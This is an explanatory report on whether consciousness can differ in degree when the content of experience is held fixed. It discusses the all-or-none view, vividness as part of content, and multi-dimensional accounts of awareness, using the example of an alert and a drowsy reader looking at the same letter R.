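# Degrees of Consciousness at Fixed Content

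## The question and its terms

Philosophers and scientists often describe one creature or state of mind as more conscious than another. The cases they compare, such as an adult and an infant or a patient before and after an anaesthetic takes effect, usually differ in many ways at once. A narrower question removes most of these differences. If two people are aware of exactly the same things in exactly the same detail, could one still be more conscious of those things than the other?

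Two people are reading the same page under the same lamp, one well rested and alert, the other struggling to stay awake. Both look at a capital R and see it as black and upright, with a small break in the ink at the foot of its leg. Their drawings of it would match, and they would be equally good at telling it from a near copy. We might naturally say that the letter is somehow more present to the alert reader, but it is hard to explain what "more" means here. It can't mean that the letter looks blacker or sharper to her, because we are assuming that it looks the same to both. Perhaps the same look strikes her more strongly, or stands out more from everything else she is aware of. Perhaps her awareness of the letter is itself greater. Or perhaps the drowsy reader's experience of the letter is just as conscious as hers, and is only accompanied by heavy eyelids and wandering thoughts.

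### Consciousness and content

In this report, "consciousness" means *phenomenal consciousness*. Lee explains in *The Light & the Room* that you have it if there is something it is like to be you; there is nothing it is like to be a rock. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, prefers to define it by examples. The positive examples include sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams, and the negative ones include the release of growth hormone and knowledge that a person isn't currently thinking about.

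The drowsy reader is less awake and slower to respond, and people do call that being less conscious, but this is a different sense of the word from the phenomenal one. Lee points out that someone who is dreaming, paralysed or dazed may lack wakefulness, responsiveness or self-awareness and still have experiences. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Philosophy of Brains site, says that it is quite definitely like something to be only partly awake. Alert wakefulness, drowsiness and dreaming are *global states*, overall conditions of a conscious subject. The two readers are in different global states, but that doesn't settle whether either is more conscious of the R in the phenomenal sense.

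The *content* of an experience is which things it presents, with which properties, and in how much detail. *Granularity* is the fineness of that detail. An experience might present a patch merely as red, or as one exact shade of red. Holding content fixed therefore means holding granularity fixed too. When people say they see something "more clearly", they usually mean that they see finer detail, which is a change in content. A reader who puts on glasses gets a new content, but this doesn't settle whether she also becomes more conscious of the old one.

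Lee's title comes from the old metaphor that being conscious is having the lights on inside. He finds two senses of "consciousness" in it. The light stands for *subjectivity*, which is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all. The lit room stands for *phenomenal character*, the particular way the creature feels. Nothing has one without the other, but two people could be exactly alike in what makes them conscious and still have very different experiences. Lee argues that talk of degrees makes most sense when applied to subjectivity. A light can be brighter, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the *way* one person feels to be greater than the way another does. In terms of the metaphor, the two readers have the same furniture in their rooms, and the question is whether one light could be brighter. The metaphor can mislead here, because a brighter light in an actual room also reveals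 more detail, and the question excludes differences in detail.

### Degrees, borderline cases and features that vary

Whether consciousness comes in degrees is easily confused with whether something can be a borderline case of consciousness. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, separates the two questions using four ordinary properties: mass, warmth, treehood and quarkhood. Mass is a *degreed property*, meaning that one thing can have more of it than another. A brick has more mass than a feather, but nothing is a borderline case of having mass. Warmth has both degrees and borderline cases; there may be no fact about whether a tepid bath is warm. Treehood has borderline cases, such as some large shrubs, but no degrees, since no oak has more treehood than another. Quarkhood has neither, since a particle either is a quark or is not, and no quark is more of a quark than another. Because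 all four combinations occur, settling whether consciousness has degrees would not settle whether it has borderline cases.

*Indeterminacy* means that there is no fact as to whether something has a property. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that phenomenal consciousness can be indeterminate. Between the clearly conscious and the clearly nonconscious, he holds, there are cases in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. There is a strong argument for this view. Lee imagines someone removing the atoms of your brain one at a time. You are conscious at the start and not at the end, so anyone who rejects borderline cases must accept that at some point a single atom made the difference. But it is also very hard to conceive of there being no fact as to whether one feels anything. However this dispute is resolved, it does not affect the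 case of the two readers, because it concerns the edge of consciousness and both of them are clearly conscious. As Lee puts it, "even the dimmest light is determinately on," so a low degree of consciousness is not a borderline case.

Nor does a vague content make for an indeterminate experience. Schwitzgebel's example is a speckled hen, which one can picture without picturing any definite number of speckles. Lee compares an impressionist painting, whose subject may be blurred although there is nothing blurred about where the paint is. The drowsy reader could see the R hazily and still be having, quite determinately, a hazy experience of an R. (He would then no longer match the alert reader in content, of course.)

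Some theorists hold that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, never takes a comparative. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, reply that it sometimes works as a *minimal-standard* adjective, which applies to anything that has the property to any degree. For example, a rod with the slightest bend is bent, though another rod can be more bent. "Tall" is different, since having some height does not make a person tall. If "conscious" can work like "bent", one can say without contradiction that every state is either conscious or not and that some conscious states are more conscious than others. The slogan that consciousness is all or nothing therefore does not by itself rule out degrees. Showing whether conscious states actually differ in degree would take a further argument about what consciousness is.

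That further argument has to take account of Lee's second distinction, between a degree of consciousness and a *degreed feature* of it. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, but this doesn't make one tree more of a tree than another. Lee observes that experiences, too, obviously vary in intensity, vivacity and complexity, as when a trumpet blast is a louder experience than a whisper, but it does not follow that consciousness itself varies. On his account, to be more conscious is to have more of whatever consciousness turns out to be, an idea he develops elsewhere into three criteria.

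Lee considers whether the size of the room could be the degree of consciousness, and rejects the idea because a dark room has a size too, so a creature with no experience would absurdly get a positive score. The letter example needs the same kind of check. Even if everybody agrees that the R is more vivid for the alert reader, vividness might vary among experiences as height varies among trees, and a taller tree is not more of a tree. To conclude that she is more conscious, we would still need a premise linking vividness to what makes her conscious in the first place.

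### The minimal pair

Testing the question requires two experiences with the same content that differ, if at all, only in degree of consciousness. We can call these a *minimal pair*, after the linguists' term for two words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat".

The alert and drowsy readers' experiences come close to matching in content, but real drowsiness would introduce differences. Tired eyes lose focus, and the letters swim. Even if the R held steady, the drowsy reader would feel a heaviness in his limbs that the alert reader does not, and that feeling is part of the content of his overall experience. One can compare only their experiences of the letter or try to match everything else as well, but a result from one approach need not hold for the other.

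A deeper difficulty is telling whether the contents match. According to *representationalism*, what an experience represents, in some versions together with how it represents it, fixes what the experience is like. A strict representationalist will treat any felt difference between the readers as proof that their contents differed. If that were the only way to compare contents, no pair of readers could count against the view. An independent check is therefore needed, and the obvious one is whether both readers can tell the R from near copies equally often. This check is far from perfect, because two people might score the same even though one of them relied partly on information that never reached his experience. But it keeps the dispute from being only about the definition of "content".

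Someone who reports only a slight impression of a stimulus may have had a faint experience of it or a full-blown experience of something faint. Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, takes this ambiguity from the philosopher Matthias Michel, who raised it against the scales on which people in experiments rate their own awareness. It threatens minimal pairs in general. If the drowsy reader says that the letter seems faint, he could mean that it looks grey to him, in which case the pair no longer holds content fixed. He could also mean that it looks as black as ever but that the blackness hardly strikes him. Only the second reading leaves anything to explain at fixed content.

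Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, offers a case from imagination which suggests that the vividness of a mental image is distinct from the brightness of the thing imagined. At least some people, he says, can vividly imagine a dim candle, which they could not do if vividness were just brightness. People can presumably also form a weak image of the midday sun. The example is good, but it separates vividness only from brightness. Images also differ in their stability, clarity and amount of detail, and a representationalist can try to explain vividness in terms of those features.

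### Vividness, focus and concentration

Even when the letter's appearance is held fixed, "more conscious of it" might mean several things. *Vividness* is how strongly or strikingly a given content is felt. Some authors use the word more broadly. Morales counts the number and clarity of a mental image's details among the things that strengthen it, which would make vividness depend in part on granularity. *Focus* is how central one content is in the field of experience relative to the others present. Lopez draws here on the philosopher Sebastian Watzl, who holds that a content can be central or peripheral only relative to what else one is experiencing at the time. *Concentration* is how far awareness is gathered on a few contents instead of spread over many, and it is a property of the whole field.

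Some arithmetic helps to keep these apart. It is an illustration only, and not a published measure of anything. Give each content *i* in a person's experience a weight *w*ᵢ. Then:

- the vividness of a content is its weight, *w*ᵢ;
- its focus is its share of the total, *f*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ);
- the concentration of the whole experience is the sum of the squared shares, *f*₁² + … + *f*ₙ².

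Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The sum equals 1 when a single content has all the weight, and 1/*n* when *n* contents share the weight equally. Suppose a reader is aware of the letter, the hum of the lamp, the pressure of the chair and the smell of tea.

| Case | Letter | Hum | Chair | Tea | Focus of letter | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
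| Starting point | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Every weight doubled | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Only the background halved | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Background gathered on the hum | 6 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Doubling every weight makes each content twice as vivid and leaves focus and concentration unchanged. This is one way to think of the difference between the drowsy reader and the alert one. Halving the background weights gives the letter more focus without making it more vivid, which is closer to what happens when a reader becomes absorbed and notices the room less. In the last case, the letter's vividness and focus stay the same, but the experience is more concentrated because the rest of the weight has collected on the hum.

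Concentration in this sense differs from attentiveness. Lopez contrasts a lifesaver watching a beach with a bored student whose mind is wandering, and suggests that the lifesaver's state involves more attention overall even if no single part of it is more central than the rest. In terms of weights, the lifesaver may have a large total spread thinly over the whole beach, which would make her state high in vividness but low in concentration.

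Adding up the weights in the illustration assumes that the strength of a sight and the strength of a hum can be measured on a common scale. Morales argues that they can, because a strong experience of one kind can weaken experiences of another, as when the pain of a stubbed toe drives out all thought of being late for work. He adds that it is almost as though a person had a limited total strength to share among simultaneous states. If that total never changed, doubling every weight would be impossible, and a content could become more vivid only by gaining focus at the expense of others. Concentration also depends on how one counts contents. Counting the letter at the starting point as two contents, its stem and the rest, with a weight of 3 each, lowers concentration from 0.42 to 0.24, although nothing in the experience has changed.

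None of the three quantities is by definition a degree of consciousness. The main answers to the question differ over whether any of them is one, and over whether they can vary at all while content stays the same. On the all-or-none view, both readers are conscious of the letter, and any difference in vividness or focus is a difference in some other feature that comes in degrees. Representationalists tend to treat vividness as part of content, broadly understood, so that a more vivid R is an R represented differently. Morales holds that felt intensity is a magnitude of experiences in its own right, which content can influence but does not fully account for. Others hold that the *awareness relation*, the relation between a subject and what the subject is aware of, considered apart from the thing itself, can be stronger in one person than in another. Lopez argues that more attention typically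 brings more consciousness. Lee thinks that we cannot answer the question until we know which theory of consciousness is true, though he also argues that most current theories imply that there are degrees.

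## The view that consciousness is all or none

The simplest answer to the question about the two readers is that both are conscious of the R and neither can be more conscious of it than the other. In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy says, "You're always either conscious or not conscious." Once you are conscious, he says, what varies is how much you are conscious of and what you do with it.

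The all-or-none view allows for differences in content and in use, and a defender can explain much of the difference between the two readers with these alone. The R looks the same to both, but the alert reader can do more with it. She notices that it begins the wrong word, she will remember its broken foot tomorrow, and if someone asks what she is looking at, she answers at once. The drowsy reader does almost nothing with it. When we say that the letter is "more present" to the alert reader, we may only be describing how much she can do with it.

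Hohwy thinks that the view also matters in clinical care. He suggests asking what a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious of, rather than how conscious she is. For example, doctors could ask whether she hears her family's voices or only unintelligible noise. Brain imaging might help to answer that, whereas a single score for how conscious she is would not distinguish the two cases.

### Two arguments against levels

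Neurologists often place patients on a scale with deep coma at the bottom, alert wakefulness at the top and conditions such as the minimally conscious state in between. Tim Bayne, Hohwy and Adrian Owen (2016), in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, argued that whatever this scale measures, it isn't how conscious people are. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024), a review of the debate, follows Lee in finding two separate arguments in their work. Lee calls them the Determinacy Objection and the Ordering Objection. The first goes roughly as follows:

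1. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view.
2. A creature either has a subjective point of view or lacks one.
3. If a creature can only have something or lack it, then no creature that has it can have more of it than another.
4. So no conscious creature is more conscious than another.

The first premise is close to what "conscious" means in the phenomenal sense. The second is hard to give up, because it is hard to imagine half a point of view. Someone who sees only a grey blur has a poor view of the world, but it is her view, just as much as it would be if she were looking across a valley on a clear day. (Anyone who accepts borderline cases of consciousness, as Schwitzgebel does, will reject the second premise, but both readers are a long way from the border.)

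The Ordering Objection starts from the differences between global states:

1. If consciousness had levels, we could rank all global states on one scale, as we can rank people by height or blood pressure.
2. Global states differ from one another in several respects at once.
3. Some states are ahead of others in one respect and behind them in another.
4. So there is no single scale, and consciousness does not have levels.

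Bayne and Carter (2018) use the psychedelic state to support the third premise. Perception and imagination seem to become richer and more vivid than in ordinary waking life, while attention and voluntary control tend to get worse, so it is hard to say whether a person in this state is above or below the normal level of consciousness.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen propose at least two dimensions in place of levels, each of which may turn out to be a family of dimensions. One concerns the *gating* of contents, which determines what can enter experience at all. A sedated person, for instance, may have only fragmented perceptions. The other concerns how widely contents are available once they are experienced, and whether the person can use them to report what she sees or guide deliberate action. Hohwy argues in Hohwy and Koroma's interview *On different ways of being conscious* that, on this picture,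 global states come in *modes*, or different ways of being conscious, rather than degrees.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions, and one can be accepted without the other. Someone persuaded by the Determinacy Objection thinks being conscious is the same in everybody, and all the variation lies in perception, attention, memory and so on. The Ordering Objection allows consciousness itself to vary, provided the variations don't form a single order.

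This matters for the readers, because the Ordering Objection gets much of its force from states that differ in content. If we hold content fixed, only availability is left to vary, and the alert reader may well have more of every kind of availability. We could then rank the two readers, though we might still doubt that we were ranking them by how conscious they are. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* argues that Bayne and his colleagues give no way of telling which variables are dimensions of consciousness. Availability illustrates the difficulty, because by Hohwy's own division it seems to belong with what a person does with consciousness. So at fixed content, the case against degrees rests almost entirely on the Determinacy Objection.

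### Carruthers on fading and thresholds

Peter Carruthers defends the all-or-none view in the post *The Negative Semantic Argument*. He holds that a mental state either is phenomenally conscious or is not, and that talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. He grants that wakefulness and perceptual awareness come in degrees. You may barely make out a shape in the mist at twilight, or hear only an indistinct mumble of voices as an anaesthetic takes hold. But on his view, it is definitely like something to see the shape or hear the mumble.

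These examples are persuasive because they explain what might otherwise look like strong evidence for degrees. Going under an anaesthetic feels like a gradual dimming. Carruthers can say that the voices lose their words, then their direction, then nearly everything else, and that the patient is fully conscious of whatever remains until nothing is left. However, the content gets poorer in both examples. A shape in the mist, for instance, presents less detail than the same shape at noon. The examples therefore show that people often describe poor content as weak awareness. They leave open whether awareness could also weaken while the content stayed the same.

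Carruthers also draws support from neuroscience. He identifies phenomenal consciousness with *globally broadcast nonconceptual content*. Nonconceptual content is content that a person can have without a concept for it, such as an exact shade that she couldn't name. The brain broadcasts content globally when it makes that content available to the many systems that handle reporting, reasoning and reflection. Carruthers says that in humans, neural activity either reaches the threshold for broadcasting or does not, so broadcasting is all or none. If both claims are right, consciousness is all or none too.

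A commenter on the post objects that no physical process is a perfectly sharp step, and suggests measuring consciousness by the number of bits of information someone is aware of. Counting bits won't help with the R, though, because two readers with the same content would get the same count. A more serious problem for the all-or-none view is that a threshold determines only whether something happens. Some fires are hotter than others, even though a log either catches fire or doesn't. Similarly, one broadcast might reach more systems than another or drive them harder, and it would take a further argument to show that these differences have nothing to do with how conscious the person is.

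Carruthers's theory applies to animals and human infants only by degrees, because their systems resemble the adult human workspace more or less closely. He argues that since phenomenal consciousness can't come in degrees, there is no fact of the matter about whether they have it. The all-or-none claim is a premise in this argument, and he gets it from how we think about consciousness in our own case. Someone less sure of that premise could keep the theory and conclude that animals and infants are conscious to a greater or lesser degree.

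### Mass and size

Lee thinks that neither the Determinacy Objection nor the Ordering Objection works. He answers the first with the example of mass. Having mass is all or none, but a brick has more mass than a feather. The third premise of the Determinacy Objection is therefore false as a general principle. If having a point of view is all or none in the same way, it might still be possible to have more of whatever a point of view consists in.

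A defender could reply that mass is an unfair comparison. To have mass is to have some amount of a quantity, and nobody has shown that having a point of view is like that. It may be more like being a quark, which doesn't come in degrees. It seems right to me that nobody has shown this, but the defender has now given up the original argument, which was supposed to get from "either you have it or you don't" to "there are no degrees". The defender needs a separate reason to think that consciousness is like being a quark, because "you either have it or you don't" is equally true of mass.

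Lee answers the Ordering Objection with the example of size. A wardrobe may be taller than a sofa while the sofa is longer than the wardrobe, and there may be no good answer to which is bigger. Both are still bigger than a matchbox. Size has degrees even though we can't rank every pair of objects by it, so the first premise of the objection is too strong.

How much of an ordering survives depends on how the dimensions combine. Here are three states with invented scores for range of content and availability, and two ways of weighting them:

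| State | Range of content | Availability | Average, equal weights | Average, content weighted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert wakefulness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Psychedelic state | 12 | 6 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Sedation | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Alert wakefulness ranks above the psychedelic state unless content gets more than two thirds of the weight, in which case the order reverses. Sedation ranks last on any weighting. If no weighting is the correct one, there may be no fact about which of the first two states is higher, but sedation is still below both. The philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden analyse words such as "healthy" in this way. Health depends on cholesterol, blood pressure and many other factors, which can usually be combined in more than one acceptable way, but some people are still plainly healthier than others.

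This reply is limited, as Lee himself points out, because consciousness might vary along a very large number of dimensions. If the dimensions vary independently, and we rank one state above another only when it is ahead on all of them, we could rank half of all pairs with two dimensions but only one pair in 512 with ten. "More conscious than" would still mean something, but it would rarely apply. The real dimensions are probably correlated, which would let us rank more pairs, and fewer of them can vary when content is fixed.

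### The exchange with Fazekas and Overgaard

So far the argument has mostly been about whole subjects and their global states. Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard (2016), in a reply to Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, agreed that global states vary along several dimensions, but thought the account left out the degrees of awareness a subject can have of a particular content. On their view, the degree depends on how, and how far, an experience of a stimulus falls short of normal, clear perception.

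Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied in a letter, *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016). According to *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, they held that conscious subjects can differ in what they experience but not in being conscious, since nobody can have "more of" a subjective point of view. On this view, perceiving a stimulus in a degraded way changes the quality of the perceptual content without changing the subject's consciousness.

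This answer contains two claims, and the first does not meet the objection. Fazekas and Overgaard were talking about how aware a subject is of one particular thing, not about how much of a point of view the subject has. Similarly, a person either is a lender or isn't, but a lender can lend a great deal to one person and very little to another. Both readers could therefore have a point of view, without qualification, while one of them was more aware of the R.

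The second claim, that degraded perception is perception with different content, is much stronger. In later work, Fazekas, Overgaard and their colleagues proposed three dimensions along which the quality of awareness varies, and linked each to a feature of the neural code:

- *intensity*, which they link to the amplitude of the code;
- *specificity*, which they link to its precision;
- *temporal stability*, which they link to its duration.

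Specificity seems to be the same thing as granularity, which makes it a matter of content. Stability is probably a matter of content too, because an R that flickers presents something different from moment to moment. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen therefore seem to be right about most of what Fazekas and Overgaard had in mind.

Intensity is harder to classify, because it has the same ambiguity as the drowsy reader's report that the letter seems faint. If the R looks just as black but strikes him less, it is not obvious how the content would differ. The proposed neural counterpart, amplitude, does not settle the matter. Anzulewicz and Wierzchoń (2018) doubt that features of experience correspond so neatly to features of the neural code, since attention affects perception differently at different stages of processing, and context and expectation also affect it. Even a clean measurement of amplitude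 would not show whether a higher amplitude made the R look blacker or made the reader more aware of it.

### What grammar can show

Carruthers says that talk of degrees makes no sense, which is partly a claim about language. Lee and Mankowitz define a *gradable adjective* as one that accepts expressions such as "more … than" and "slightly", and that corresponds to a property that comes in degrees. "Tall" is gradable and "prime", said of a number, is not. As the previous section explained, they propose that "conscious" sometimes works like "bent". They also point out that competent speakers disagree about whether talk of degrees is meaningful. Anyone who thinks it is must explain why some philosophers hear nonsense, and anyone who thinks it isn't must explain why so many scientists think they understand it.

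Sceptics have a fairly good answer. People who say that a patient is more conscious than she was an hour ago may only mean that she is more awake, so everyday comparisons are weak evidence about consciousness in the phenomenal sense.

Sceptics can also point out that "what it's like" combines badly with expressions of degree, an objection that Lee and Mankowitz take up. For example, "There is slightly something it is like to be a frog" is hardly English. But a sentence can sound wrong because of how it is built, even when the property it is about comes in degrees. "The brick more has mass than the feather" sounds wrong too, although the brick does have more mass.

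Well-formed comparisons don't prove much either. "This house is more haunted than that one" is good English, although no house is haunted. In *Awareness by Degree*, Silva and Siscoe (2025) argue that "aware that" passes all the standard tests for gradability, whereas "knows that" does not, and they take this as strong support for the view that awareness of facts comes in degrees. A reader could be more aware, in their sense, that the R has a broken foot. But this is awareness of a fact, and it doesn't follow that her experience of the letter is any more conscious. The grammatical evidence is therefore at most a reply to the charge that the question about the two readers is meaningless.

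### What is left for degrees to explain

None of these arguments proves that degrees of consciousness are impossible. But Lee's replies show only that consciousness could be like mass, and give no reason to think that it is. We can put the brick and the feather on a balance to see which has more mass, and a defender of the all-or-none view can fairly ask how we would compare the two readers' consciousness. If the alert reader can tell the R from closer copies, she probably has finer content. If she answers faster or remembers the letter for longer, she is making better use of that content. We would need a difference in experience that remained when content and use both matched, and neither the example of mass nor the grammar of "conscious" gives us one.

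But the two sides can disagree about where consciousness ends and its use begins. Suppose the alert reader remembers the R the next day and the drowsy reader doesn't. Hohwy can say that she did more with an experience that was no more conscious than his. Someone who believes in degrees can say that she remembers it *because* she was more conscious of it. If we allow use to vary between the readers, defenders of the all-or-none view can always attribute the difference to use. If we insist that use must match as well, we may be ruling out the very effects that would reveal a difference in degree.

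## The view that vividness is part of content

Vividness is the most natural candidate for a difference between experiences that match in both content and use. Perhaps the alert reader sees the R more vividly than the drowsy reader does, although both see the same black letter and do the same things with it. Some philosophers deny that this could happen, because they hold that vividness is part of content. On their view, a more vivid experience always presents something different from a less vivid one, so two experiences that differ in vividness are never a minimal pair.

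It is hard to assess this view without knowing what vividness is, and people use the word for several different things.

### How psychologists measure vividness

Most research on vividness concerns mental images, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate their own images. The best-known questionnaire is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which David Marks published in 1973. People rate their images from 1, "perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision", to 5, no image at all (Riley and Davies 2023, *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model*). The top rating on an older questionnaire, in which people imagine such things as the sun sinking below the horizon, is "perfectly clear and vivid".

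Both scales measure clarity and vividness together, so someone who imagines a friend's face with great force but hazily has no obvious answer to choose. The scales also don't explain the word "vivid", except by comparison with real seeing. Marks (2023), in *Phenomenological Studies of Visual Mental Imagery*, defines vividness as a combination of clarity, colourfulness and liveliness. Liveliness, on his definition, includes animation, feeling and solidity, among other things. Clarity combines brightness with sharpness, so a dim, sharp image and a bright, blurred one could easily get the same score.

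The ratings are still useful. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences*, a survey of how people imagine, describes vividness as ill defined but a robust measure. People with higher scores were much more likely to picture scenes and characters when reading fiction (a correlation of 0.74) and to experience their daydreams visually (0.72). But a score can be robust even though it combines different things. We couldn't use a pupil's average mark to find out whether she is better at French than another pupil who is equally good at mathematics, even if the mark predicts a great deal about her. Similarly, we can't use a rating that mixes vividness with detail to find out whether vividness can vary while detail stays fixed.

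### Kind's doubts about the notion

In *Imaginative Vividness* (2017), the philosopher Amy Kind considers four features that people might have in mind when they call a mental image vivid, and argues that none of them is vividness.

One candidate is clarity. When Kind imagines her spouse while he is away, the image seems less clear than seeing him would be, but it isn't fuzzy like her clock when she first wakes up or a photograph that needs sharpening. (Some people will disagree, because they find that an imagined clock looks much as a real one does without their glasses.) Amount of detail does no better, because an image of a plain white wall can be just as vivid as an image of a chequered one. Definiteness of detail also fails, because a person can imagine a tiger with no definite number of stripes as vividly as she imagines an all-black panther. Brightness fails for the same reason as in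 Morales's example of the dim candle, and colour intensity fails because people can vividly imagine the stabbing in *Psycho* in black and white.

Vividness might instead consist in having enough of several such features. Kind replies that a list of features is not yet an account of vividness, and she doubts that anyone can turn it into one. She concludes that the notion is "so problematic as to be philosophically untenable."

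Her examples show that vividness is not identical to any one of the four features. They are weaker evidence that the features don't contribute to vividness, because most of the examples compare images of different things. A white wall has almost no detail to leave out, so an image of it can be complete with very little in it. A fairer test would compare two images of the same chequered wall, one with every square in place and one with only a vague impression of squares. Many people would call the complete image more vivid. The tiger example is also what we should expect if "vivid" covers two or more qualities that vary separately, since an image with vague stripes could still count as vivid because of its force.

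Someone who shares Kind's doubts can therefore split the notion of vividness instead of giving it up. One proposal is to separate vivid *images* from vivid *imaginative experiences*. A mental image is vivid to the extent that it accurately imitates what perception would be like, at least in some respects. An imaginative experience is vivid if it is intense, which usually means that it involves the person's emotions and body, and it need not resemble the real experience at all. In *The Magic Mountain*, Thomas Mann describes snow-covered rocks as crouching gnomes. This may lead readers to imagine the landscape intensely, even though someone walking through it would probably be thinking about other things, such as the snow in their boots.

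This explains why fiction can move us more than a careful inventory of the same scene, and why an image that moves us may be a poor guide to what the scene would look like. But it doesn't show that vividness can vary while content stays fixed. The reader is still supposed to imagine some rocks under snow, but she does so partly by picturing gnomes, which someone working from a plain description doesn't do.

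### Intensity and specificity

Fazekas (2024), in *Vividness and content*, divides vividness in a different place. He argues that the usual psychological measures conflate two dimensions along which experiences of every kind vary:

- *subjective intensity*, or how strong an experience is;
- *subjective specificity*, or how definite it is, as opposed to generic.

The dimensions are common to all the senses, but the factors that determine them differ. In vision, intensity plausibly depends on brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and specificity on the sharpness of edges and the fineness of detail. Marks's "clarity" involves both dimensions, because it includes brightness, which belongs with intensity, and sharpness, which belongs with specificity.

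Fazekas also identifies neural underpinnings for the visual factors, consistent with the earlier proposal about amplitude and precision. According to *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, precision here means low variance. The same approach extends to experiences that no outside stimulus causes. *Perceptual Representations and the Vividness of Stimulus-Triggered and Stimulus-Independent Experiences* starts from evidence that posterior brain regions supply the contents of perception, mental imagery, hallucinations, dreams and mind wandering alike. If so, an imagined R could be less vivid than a seen R for the same kinds of reasons that one seen R is less vivid than another.

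A toy model, not taken from any of these papers, shows how amplitude and precision might not always change together. Suppose a row of cells in the visual cortex responds to lines, and each cell prefers a slightly different angle. When a reader looks at the slanting leg of the R, the activity along the row forms a bell-shaped hump with height *A* and width *σ*. A taller hump is a more intense response, and a narrower one is roughly a more specific response. If the cells are evenly spaced and each has independent random noise with a variance equal to its average response, the smallest possible error in estimating the angle from this activity is proportional to √(*σ*/*A*).

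| Response to the leg of the R | Height *A* | Width *σ* | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and narrow | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Strong and wide | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Strong and narrow | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |

The weak, narrow response and the strong, wide one allow equally good judgements of the angle, so two people could get the same score on a test even if their experiences were quite different. If the response gets stronger without changing width, the error falls. In a brain like this, a stronger response would normally bring finer discrimination, even though strength and fineness are different things.

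On Fazekas's view, intensity and specificity make up vividness, and vividness is part of the content of perception. The visual factors make it easy to see why someone would think so:

1. Specificity is a matter of how much detail an experience presents, so it belongs to content.
2. Intensity depends on brightness, contrast and saturation.
3. Brightness, contrast and saturation are ways that things look, so they belong to content too.
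4. So if vividness consists of intensity and specificity, it cannot change unless content does.

The second step is the weak point. Brightness, contrast and saturation clearly affect how intense an experience is, but the argument works only if nothing else does. Otherwise the intensity could vary while the letter looked the same.

Some evidence connects vividness with visual properties. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Vividness* reports that the visual properties of people's mental images track how vivid they rate them, and that properties averaged over the whole group track the ratings even better. People therefore seem to agree to some extent on what a vivid image looks like. Memory may work differently. *Rethinking Vividness*, whose first experiment had 122 participants, concludes that how vividly people recall a picture depends more on what kind of thing it shows than on its colour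 and brightness. Morales-Torres, Davis and Cabeza (2026) develop this work in *What makes memories vivid?* The finding counts against explaining vividness by low-level visual factors alone, but not against treating vividness as content, because what a picture shows is also content. Neither result shows whether vividness could still vary if all of these properties matched.

### Four ways for an experience to be degraded

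The division into intensity and specificity grew out of an earlier, longer list. In *A Multi‐Factor Account of Degrees of Awareness*, Fazekas and Overgaard (2017) argue that awareness comes in degrees. They describe four ways an experience can be degraded and pair each with a property of the underlying perceptual representation. One of these properties is availability to working memory, the short-term store that holds information ready for use.

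| The experience is | Property of the representation | Example with the R |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | Availability to working memory | The stem comes through, but the leg does not |
| Less salient | Intensity | The letter barely stands out from the page |
| Too generic | Precision | It looks like a capital, perhaps an R or a K |
| Flash-like | Stability | It appears for an instant and is gone |

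An experience can also be degraded at one level of processing and not at another. The visual system picks out light and dark, then edges, then solid shapes, then particular objects. Conscious Entities' *Ways to be less conscious* explains that, on this account, we need not be equally clear at every level. A reader might see every edge of the R sharply without recognising it as a letter, or recognise it at once from a smudge.

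Fazekas and Overgaard hold that whatever changes these four properties is what changes the degree of awareness. Attention is one such cause. Anzulewicz and Wierzchoń raised an objection in *Shades of Awareness on the Mechanisms Underlying the Quality of Conscious Representations* (2018). In their reply, Fazekas and Overgaard (2018) largely agreed, and allowed that higher-level attention and factors other than attention might also affect the quality of an experience. This concession is reasonable and barely weakens their account, which is mainly about what varies and only secondarily about what makes it vary.

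The earlier account is harder to reconcile with the later one. If intensity and precision measure how aware someone is, and are also part of content, then a person can become more aware of the R in these respects only by becoming aware of something different. Fazekas and Overgaard could accept this and take "more aware" to mean something like "having an experience closer to normal, clear perception". But then the two readers would be equally aware of the R as far as intensity and precision go, simply because their contents match. The account would also be much closer to Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's position than the earlier exchange suggested.

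Availability to working memory is the exception. The whole R could look the same to both readers while only one could hold its leg in mind long enough to draw it. That would be a difference at fixed content, but defenders of the all-or-none view would count it as a difference in how the content is used.

### A faint letter and a blurred one

Suppose a reader with her glasses on looks at an R printed in very pale grey ink. She can see the break at its foot and would notice if the leg were slightly too long, but the letter hardly stands out from the paper. She then takes her glasses off and looks at a page with the same R in solid black. Now the letter is the most striking thing on the page, but its edges look blurred and she can no longer see the break.

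If she had to rate both experiences on a single five-point scale, she might give each a 3. But they differ on both of Fazekas's dimensions. The pale letter is low in intensity and high in specificity, and the black one is the reverse. As with the wardrobe and the sofa, there may be no answer to which is greater overall. The contents also clearly differ, since in one case she sees a pale letter with a broken foot and in the other a dark blur shaped roughly like an R.

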